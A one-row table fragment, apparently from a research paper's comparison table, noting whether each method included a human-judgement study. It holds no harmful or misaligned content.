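| Human judgement | No study | No study in the main experiments | No study in the main experiments |
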